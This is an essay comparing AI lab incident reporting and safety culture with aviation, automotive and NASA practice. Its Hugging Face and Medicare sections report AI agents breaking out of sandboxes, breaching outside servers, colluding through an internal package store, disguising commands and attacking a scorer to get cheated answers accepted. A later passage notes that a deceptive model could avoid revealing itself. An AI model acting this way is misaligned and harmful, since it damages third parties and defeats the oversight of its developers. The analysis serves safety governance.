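Car regulation relies less on trust. Since June 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, and it publishes the reports with the companies' names. Companies originally had one day to report the most serious crashes, and since June 2025 they have had five. They get no immunity for reporting a crash and can be fined for hiding one. This makes it harder to keep an embarrassing crash quiet. But the requirement doesn't cover near misses, and the reports don't include total miles driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them alone.

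On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi braked but hit her. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise staff met regulators the next day. They planned to play a video that included the dragging rather than describe it, but a poor internet connection apparently interrupted the video, and they didn't mention the dragging aloud. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the meeting with California's motor vehicle department. The firm blamed the omission on poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, not a plan to deceive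 them. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, citing safety and the missing information. The chief executive resigned in November. Cruise later agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, plus $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge over a false report. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. GM cited cost and competition, so incomplete disclosure wasn't the only reason. But Cruise never fully recovered its permission to operate, even though it had corrected the software fault within about five weeks.

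### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 followed two months of smaller incidents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how agents used Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, first to exchange notes and later to reach the internet.

| Date | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents stuck on training tasks left each other notes, and some got online | An internal team saw some of this activity |
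| 26–27 June | Agents in a hacking test took administrator control of Artifactory, and a monitor raised an alert | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity made Artifactory crash | Staff took it offline, blocked the routes they knew about and told its maker about the flaw |
| 7–8 July | Hacking tests resumed, and agents found a new way to exchange notes | Nobody stopped them |
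| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI didn't know |
| 19–21 July | A monitor detected suspicious activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and published it the next day |

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that AI agents had attacked it. OpenAI asked the company whether the attack had affected OpenAI, as Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some passwords, learned that it had already done so, and realised from this that OpenAI's own agents had carried out the attack. The agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. They had also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

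The warnings in May and June resemble United's near miss. The maker of Artifactory learned of the flaw in its software because software companies have an established way to report such flaws. But OpenAI accepts that the leaders responsible for its incident response did not grasp the importance of the agents' messages, so the warning in those messages hardly spread even within OpenAI.

OpenAI then invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. The three published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on 26 August. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, spoke in some depth to nine researchers, and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and private reasoning. They took no fee, though OpenAI supplied roughly $400,000 of computing credits.

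The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit couldn't be exploited. The agents soon worked out how to generate the correct answers, but believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were trying to defeat.

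Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined anyway, partly to help the others. Some gave up their own chance of success to run experiments for the group. The problem was much more than a poorly secured sandbox, and the investigators could see this only because OpenAI gave them the agents' private reasoning.

There was a lot they couldn't check:

- OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. This left out the notes in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems.
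- The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response or its planned repairs, or how training had produced the behaviour.
- They couldn't run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they could indicate where it had removed something important.

CyberScoop reports that OpenAI has since found its models can be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and tools. The outside investigators can't confirm this claim because they didn't assess the safeguards.

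The evidence was also less secure than flight recorder data. At least 7% of the transcripts contained small tests in which agents disguised the commands they were running. The investigators found no sign that agents had concealed their actions on a larger scale, but couldn't rule it out. The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues warn that these agents made errors and might have been too charitable, or even deceptive.

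They are also unusually open about their worry that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. They acknowledge that this influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. The NTSB doesn't face this pressure because it can investigate accidents without being invited.

### Three dates in the Medicare case

While reviewing past runs after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI found that an agent researching medical spending had broken into an Australian government website that publishes Medicare statistics. The agent read internal files and wrote a small test file to the server, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, but the delay caused more anger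 than the damage.

| Step | Date in 2026 | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gains access | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | – |
| OpenAI discovers it | By 12 August | About 55 days |
| OpenAI notifies the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | About 29 days |
| The prime minister's office hears | 19 September | 9 days |

Most of these dates come from government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery one day earlier.

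Each interval has a different explanation. For the first 55 days, neither OpenAI nor the government detected the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed it. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI chose to wait the next 29 days because it wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account, and later accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. It then wrote to a public inbox for security tips that staff checked once a day. The government was responsible for the last nine days of delay.

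Annex 13 deals with the second kind of delay by separating the preliminary report from the final one, so investigators can share basic facts before they understand the cause. OpenAI now has something similar. By mid-September it had said it would take no more than six business days to publish incidents that were ready for disclosure, and no more than twelve for those needing a minor investigation.

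### What AI developers have to report

Three laws create reporting duties for frontier developers:

| Law | What it covers | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
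| California's SB 53 | Deaths or injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some deception by models | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar incidents | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe one happened | From January 2027 |

The California law might not have required a report on either OpenAI case. Nobody was hurt, so the only clause likely to apply was the one covering a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face agents did disguise commands, but they were trying to fool a scoring program, and the law exempts tests designed to provoke this kind of deception. Lawyers could dispute both points. An aviation regulator would have counted a break-in of this size as a serious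 incident.

The American deadlines also start only once the developer knows, or has reason to believe, that something happened. If California's rule had covered the Medicare case, OpenAI would have missed the deadline by about two weeks, but the 55 days before discovery wouldn't have counted. A developer with poor monitoring therefore gets more time to report an incident. California will publish anonymous summaries from 2027, but only once a year, which is too slow to warn another lab that its agents may be passing messages to each other.

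### An independent investigator

OpenAI's Sam Altman has named the NTSB as a model for AI, yet his company decided which questions outsiders could investigate after its worst incident. METR wants independent researchers to look for root causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, they would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally they could also retrain a model without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the METR and Redwood report argued that the law should require NTSB-style investigations after serious incidents if companies won't accept them voluntarily.

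In 2022 the United States set up a review panel for software, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was modelled loosely on the NTSB and made up of officials and industry experts. In 2024 the board found that Microsoft could have prevented an intrusion in which Chinese hackers read American officials' email. But it had no power to demand evidence, and some members worked for companies in the industry it investigated. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members while they were investigating Chinese attacks on telephone companies. An AI investigator would need a law that protects its budget and members, and the power to open an investigation without the developer's consent.

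It would also need control of the evidence from the first day. Locking away the main Hugging Face model was a reasonable safety measure, but it prevented investigators from testing their explanations on the model. They could have done so if OpenAI had kept a copy running in a sealed laboratory, though that would have carried some risk of another escape.

### Can near misses replace accidents?

Aviation could learn from crashes because each one killed a limited number of people and left others able to investigate. David Robinson objects to relying on trial and error for AI because a loss of control might not leave anyone able to learn from it. One reply is that near misses can teach the same lessons. TWA 514 supports this reply, since United's report had identified the hazard six weeks before the crash. One of the Hugging Face investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called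 that attack a major warning shot but added that it "might be the last one we get".

A near miss helps only if someone recognises it. Aviation is good at spotting near misses partly because of the accidents it has already had. United's pilots could see their mistake because the chart showed the safe altitude and everyone knew from decades of crashes what happens below it. OpenAI's on-call staff had nothing comparable on 27 June. They correctly worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network, but didn't think they needed to stop the test.

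Near misses can also draw attention to the wrong danger. Before an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, managers were reassured by a low rate of personal injuries. Falls and cuts have different causes from explosions, so the injury rate was a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. Counting sandbox escapes could mislead an AI developer in a similar way. The Hugging Face agents discussed their plans at length on a message board that investigators could later read, but a more capable model with the goal of escaping control would have good reason to avoid causing near misses until it predicted that an attempt would succeed.

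So the reply works for weaknesses that tend to cause small failures before large ones, such as open network connections, ignored alerts and slow shutdowns. All of these showed up in 2026 before anyone was hurt, and developers who share them promptly can help each other avoid the same mistakes. The reply doesn't work for a model that hides its intentions, because a safe model and a patient, deceptive one would both have a clean record.

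## Dissent, responsibility and safety culture

Nobody learns from a near miss if the person who spots it keeps quiet or is overruled. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account is third-hand, since *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from 20 House Democrats, which cites *The New York Times*. If it is accurate, the executives heard the warning and put the release schedule first.

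### Where aircraft and car makers argue

The older industries argue a great deal before anyone flies or drives, contrary to one of the two claims behind the comparison with AI, which is that they replaced open debate with discipline. American law generally requires a regulator to publish a proposed safety rule, take comments from anyone and answer the significant objections. When the FAA proposed in 2023 that charter companies adopt formal safety management, small operators complained about the burden. The final rule gave them an extra year and excused one-pilot businesses from some requirements.

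People who lose an argument over a safety rule can challenge the decision in court. In 1981 NHTSA scrapped a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Insurers sued, and two years later the Supreme Court held that the agency hadn't given adequate reasons for scrapping it. Standards committees argue too, as the 1,800 comments on aviation's draft machine learning standard show.

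Much of the arguing inside a company happens at reviews. At a design review, engineers from outside the team question a design before the company commits to building it. At a readiness review, the managers responsible for each part of a machine must say whether they know of any reason not to fly.

Operators have much less room to argue once the machine is running. A flight crew with a fire warning follows the checklist and raises any problems with its wording after landing, although the captain may depart from the rules as far as the emergency requires. A worker on Toyota's line does the job the standard way or pulls the cord, and suggests a better way later. The claim is therefore about right for operations, where people can follow a procedure without arguing because others have already debated it, but wrong for design and rule-making.

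A frontier developer needs the discipline to pause work when a security alert goes off, and the habit of debating decisions such as whether to train a model that may reach the Critical threshold.

### The night before Challenger

NASA planned to launch the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 with seven people on board. The shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, built the boosters under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama.

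The forecast for the night before the launch was well below freezing. That evening, Thiokol's engineers told NASA by teleconference that the rubber O-rings would seal the joints more slowly in the cold. On the coldest previous launch, the O-rings had been at 53°F, and more hot gas had leaked past them than on any other flight. Thiokol recommended against launching below that temperature.

NASA's managers objected strongly. The launch had already been postponed five times, according to The Public's Radio. The managers pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, and Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

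Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately. Allan McDonald, its senior representative at the launch site, later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the break lasted about half an hour. Two engineers, Arnie Thompson and Roger Boisjoly, made their case again to the managers in Utah. In Boisjoly's account, which the Online Ethics Center publishes, the managers stared at them coldly and the two stopped arguing. The senior manager, Jerry Mason, then told the head of engineering, Bob Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol returned to the call, described the temperature data as inconclusive and recommended launching. McDonald refused to sign the recommendation, so a manager in Utah signed it.

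Hot gas burned through a joint in the right-hand booster, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after lift-off. Everyone on board died.

Normally a contractor had to show that its equipment was ready to fly, but that night NASA's managers in effect asked the engineers to show that it would fail. The Public's Radio quotes Brian Russell, who was a programme manager at Thiokol: "It's impossible to prove that it's unsafe." If NASA had kept to the usual burden of proof, inconclusive data would have been a reason to wait.

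The engineers also had a stronger case than they presented. They compared flights on which the O-rings had suffered damage, and those flights seemed to show damage in warm and cold weather alike. The commission later added the flights without damage. All four launches at 63°F or below had damaged rings, against three of the 20 launches at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was:

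(7 ÷ 24) × (6 ÷ 23) × (5 ÷ 22) × (4 ÷ 21) ≈ 0.3%

This slightly overstates the evidence, because the commission chose the dividing line after seeing the results. But a few more hours with the data might have changed the outcome.

The Presidential Commission found that the people who made the final decision didn't know about Thiokol's first recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition, and that they probably wouldn't have launched if they had known all the facts. According to the Online Ethics Center, McDonald discovered at the launch site that a Marshall manager on the call had not passed the concerns on. The debate had involved only people who wanted to launch and a contractor that depended on them.

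### Normalization of deviance

The commission also found that managers at NASA and Thiokol had first failed to recognise the problem with the joint, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable flight risk. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how capable people could do this.

The design assumed that hot gas would never damage an O-ring, but it did on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Engineers tested how much erosion a ring could survive, found that the damage was well within the limit and accepted it. When later flights came back with worse damage, they analysed it again and widened the range they considered normal. Every safe landing seemed to confirm their judgement. In 1985 Marshall placed a launch constraint on the joint, which barred any flight unless someone resolved the problem or waived the constraint. Mulloy waived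 it for every flight that followed.

Vaughan called this "normalization of deviance". A group departs from its own standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure gradually becomes the new standard.

Her account places the blame differently from the commission's. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission concluded that managers knew or should have known that the joints were dangerous, and failed to tell senior officials or act promptly. Vaughan thought that the managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures, and that the engineers had themselves approved earlier flights with damaged rings. Her account explains the years before the launch better than it explains the teleconference, where Thiokol's managers overruled engineers who were plainly objecting. It is also more worrying for anyone who relies on discipline, because people can follow every procedure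 while the procedures slowly come to permit something dangerous.

In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a hacking test could continue, although agents had been misbehaving since May. This looks a bit like normalization of deviance, but the period was short, and inexperience may explain the advice just as well. A developer can make such drift easier to notice by writing down which results will end a test before it starts. Anyone who wants to continue after such a result then has to change the limit openly.

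### Technical authority and recorded dissent

In 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers asked for photographs of the damage, but managers refused. The shuttle broke apart on its return, killing seven more people. The accident board found that engineers once again had to prove that a situation was unsafe. It recommended a technical authority with no responsibility for schedule or budget.

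NASA now has separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and crew health. Their funding comes from outside the programmes they oversee, and a programme manager needs their agreement to depart from one of their requirements. NASA also has a formal dissent process. Someone who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or raise a dissent. The two sides then write down the facts they agree on, each position and the reasons for it, and send the document up a level. It can go as far as NASA's administrator.

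In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded a "no-go" before a flight of the shuttle Discovery, because foam could still break off from part of the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They didn't appeal, since the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery landed safely, but that is only weak evidence that Griffin was right, just as earlier safe landings were weak evidence that the shuttle's O-rings were safe. Unlike the officials who launched Challenger, though, Griffin knew who disagreed with him and why.

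A frontier developer could copy most of this without a new law. OpenAI's written dissents and its veto for the head of safety are similar on paper. The separate funding and careers would be harder to copy, because employees of a private company all depend on the same revenue and often own shares in the company.

### Speaking up in the cockpit

In December 1978 the crew of United Airlines Flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while the captain dealt with a landing gear problem. The other two crew members mentioned the falling fuel level several times but never insisted that he land. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed in a suburb, killing ten people.

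Investigators recommended training captains to listen and junior crew to be more assertive. This training became crew resource management (CRM), which United introduced in 1981. A first officer learns to state the problem, propose an action and ask for a reply: "We have 15 minutes of fuel. We should land now. Do you agree?" Many airlines teach that if a pilot ignores two such challenges, the other pilot takes control. The captain keeps the final say but is supposed to ask the crew about any doubts before deciding. The captain of United Flight 232, which lost all its hydraulics in 1989, credited CRM with helping his crew reach Sioux City.

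The evidence for CRM is decent but incomplete. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies in 2001 and found that crews generally liked the training, learned from it and behaved differently in simulators. They couldn't establish whether it prevents crashes, largely because crashes are rare.

Speaking up is harder when the mistake is your own. A just culture protects people who make honest mistakes but not people who are reckless, so somebody has to tell the two apart. The psychologist James Reason suggested asking whether another person with the same training would probably have done the same thing in the same situation. OpenAI's on-call staff in June would probably pass this test, because they misjudged something new. Punishing them would teach their colleagues to keep quiet. An engineer who switched off a monitor to meet a deadline would fail the test. Many cases are less clear, and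 it matters a lot whether employees trust the person who decides them.

### An accountable executive, and two companies with plenty of rules

A safety management system is meant to make this behaviour routine across a company. US airlines have had to have one since 2018. The company sets a safety policy, identifies and controls hazards, checks whether the controls work, and trains and informs staff. It must also name an accountable executive, who has final authority over the operation and controls its money and staff. This executive remains responsible for any work they delegate, so nobody can shift the blame to a safety department that had no budget.

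In April 2024 the FAA extended the duty to companies that design and build aircraft, with a deadline of May 2027 for existing ones. Congress had ordered this in a law passed after the 737 MAX crashes. Boeing already had a voluntary system and General Motors had detailed, long-standing procedures, so their experience shows how much such systems can achieve by themselves.

In February 2014 GM began recalling about 2.6 million cars with a faulty ignition switch. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn the switch out of the "run" position, which shut off the engine and disabled the airbags. GM had known about the stalling for a decade. Anton Valukas, a lawyer the company hired to investigate, reported in May 2014 that its engineers had classed the stalling as a customer convenience issue because they didn't realise the airbags would fail. They rejected a fix in 2005 partly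 because of its cost. In 2006 an engineer approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number, so colleagues who later compared older and newer cars couldn't see why only some had the problem. An expert working for a dead driver's family found the change in 2013.

A series of committees had discussed the switch. Employees described the "GM nod", when everyone in a meeting agreed to a plan that nobody meant to carry out, and the "GM salute", crossed arms with each hand pointing at someone else. Valukas found no deliberate cover-up, but no individual was responsible for solving the problem. GM's compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

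The expert panel that reviewed Boeing's safety culture reported in February 2024, a few weeks after the Alaska Airlines door plug blew out. It had read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and interviewed more than 250 people. It found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees over safety culture. Boeing's procedures were complicated and kept changing, and many employees couldn't explain how the safety management system applied to their work. The panel doubted that Boeing's reporting channel, Speak Up, protected people from retaliation, partly because reports could go back to managers in the employee's own chain of command. Boeing had the documents a regulator would want to see, but they had less effect on the factory floor than its executives believed.

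### Robinson's essay and the resignations

David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's main rulebook, criticises the company's culture more than its rules in an essay in *The Atlantic*. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he argues that OpenAI's approach to safety starts with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise, and that humility doesn't come naturally to people who have succeeded through extreme confidence. Asianet Newsable reports that he also complains of "perpetual sprints". In excerpts published by the blogger thezvi, he says that in three and a half years he never, as far as he knows, met a colleague who had experience of making aircraft fly safely or running a nuclear reactor.

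According to People Matters, OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. It has done both, but the reply doesn't address his point about the company's habits or whom it hires.

People who know OpenAI well disagree about the practice he blames most, iterative deployment, which means releasing a model, learning from problems and strengthening the safeguards. In an exchange that appears in the same post by thezvi, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, says he regrets having promoted the idea. He thinks companies should learn from experience what they can't learn any other way, but objects when they ship flaws they already know about. Flight tests are similarly meant to discover the unexpected, and nobody sells an aircraft with a known catastrophic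 fault. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that iterative deployment was a massive success, because it would be how the industry learned that further scaling was dangerous. Brundage answered that people mean many different things by the term, and that he regrets the "license to sloppiness" it gave.

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had made a similar complaint about AI safety researchers in 2021, agreed with the core of Robinson's critique. He thought practices that had suited models a year earlier were no longer enough.

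Robinson wasn't the first to leave over this. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI, wrote when he left in 2024 that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026 the head of Anthropic's safeguards research team resigned, warning that "the world is in peril" (Entrepreneur, *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*). In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, left Anthropic and said that the leading labs were "gambling with our lives" (The Standard, *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*).

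A resignation shows that someone was worried enough to give up a good job, but not that the danger is real. Boisjoly could point to a specific O-ring at a specific temperature. Coxon's warning that AI could wipe out humanity is much harder to check, and Leike's complaint about priorities is hard to judge from outside the company.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. (Korbak co-wrote the design for supervising an untrusted agent that Mylius later analysed with STPA.) According to the fullest account, Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* report), OpenAI was looking for the source of an article about the internal design of its Astra model. Its security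 staff asked to see the researchers' personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders said the investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described publicly. The leaders said the company forgives good-faith mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

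The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company, and that OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Greenblatt denies leaking to reporters. According to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Korbak says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. Wang says the company gave her a different reason, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove this access and that she reported opening a sensitive message by mistake.

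Outsiders can't tell who is right because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. A company is entitled to protect its designs, and an aerospace company would also dismiss someone for leaking them. But Korbak, who is not a neutral source, says his former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside groups. That fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI had good grounds for dismissal, because employees can't tell what was and wasn't allowed.

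American aviation workers can take disputes like this outside the company. An airline employee who is dismissed after reporting a safety violation can complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the airline to reinstate them. Congress extended this protection to aircraft manufacturers' employees in 2020. California's SB 53 gives some protection to frontier developers' staff who are responsible for assessing or managing severe risks, if they report a danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It also requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law probably wouldn't cover a conversation with an outside researcher, even one who was helping with an investigation the company had invited.

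### What developers promise their staff

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria, many of which they adapted from aviation, nuclear power and finance. The median overall score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. Three of the criteria correspond closely to practices described above:

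| Criterion | Highest scores | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| An executive in charge of risk | Anthropic, 75% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Risk culture in daily work | Nvidia, 75%; Anthropic and xAI, 50% | Eight scored 10% or less |
| Protection for speaking up | Anthropic and G42, 90%; Microsoft and xAI, 75% | OpenAI scored 25%, and most others 10% or less |

Nvidia's framework mentions regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early warning signs. In its framework, Anthropic promises anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation, and no contract terms that would stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI had a whistleblower policy, but its framework didn't promise to protect whistleblowers from retaliation. Until 2024, departing OpenAI staff had to sign agreements not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep their vested shares.

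Stelling and colleagues warn that they scored documents, not conduct. Boeing would have done well on a test like this. xAI scored 75% for protecting people who speak up but only 5% for its measures to reduce risk, which suggests that a promise about culture is easy to write. The low scores are still informative, because the typical company fell further short of the best available practice in governance than in any technical area, even though a step such as naming a responsible executive requires no new science.

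### Does public protest mean that internal channels have failed?

Employees who can get problems fixed at work have little reason to announce their resignations in magazines, so the number doing so suggests that something is wrong. However, the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed had chances to speak up. Balesni says he spoke to a senior executive and a board member about his proposal that companies should avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. On 11 September Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. He lost his job three weeks later. OpenAI's staff apparently could argue with its leaders but had nowhere to appeal when the leaders disagreed.

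The older industries needed protest too. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Ralph Nader, in his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, rejected the car makers' view that crashes were mostly the fault of drivers. GM hired private detectives to investigate him, and the scandal helped pass the 1966 safety law. The Challenger commission learned about the teleconference because McDonald told it. Thiokol then took away much of his authority and restored it only after members of Congress objected. He later led the redesign of the booster joint.

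Protest mattered most where employees or critics had no regulator or investigator to turn to. Staff at frontier developers are still largely in that position. Robinson thinks stronger safety incentives have to come from outside the companies, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*.

Better channels for dissent wouldn't settle every dispute. By late November, researchers and executives at Anthropic and OpenAI were divided over whether to keep developing the most advanced models, according to an Axios report summarised in Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns*. NASA staff can use their dissent process to decide whether a particular joint is fit to fly in the cold, but it wasn't designed to decide whether people should build rockets. An AI company's staff can't decide on the public's behalf whether people should build the most advanced models.

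### Why a company can't simply install a safety culture

Robinson wants AI companies to bring in people who know how older industries handle danger. That would help, but Kroll and colleagues warn against treating safety as a set of separate fixes. They describe companies that carry out audits and fill in documents without asking whether these improve safety, in workplaces where nobody wants bad news and everyone is always in a rush. They recommend senior safety posts with real standing, and rewards for "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for flaws in a plan.

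In 1984 GM reopened a closed factory in Fremont, California, that had been notorious for absenteeism and poor quality, as a joint venture with Toyota. Toyota's managers rehired most of the same workers, gave them a cord to stop the line and came to help when they pulled it. Within about two years the cars were nearly as good as those Toyota built in Japan. GM then tried to copy this culture at its plant in Van Nuys, near Los Angeles. It trained the staff in the new methods and installed the same cords, but still judged managers by how many cars they produced. Workers got into trouble for stopping the line, so they let faulty cars go by.

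John Shook, who worked for Toyota on the Fremont project, concluded that its managers changed the culture by changing what people did every day, and that attitudes followed. A developer therefore can't create a safety culture by hiring a few airline safety managers. Its staff will learn more from how it treats the first engineer who halts an expensive training run over an alert that turns out to be false.
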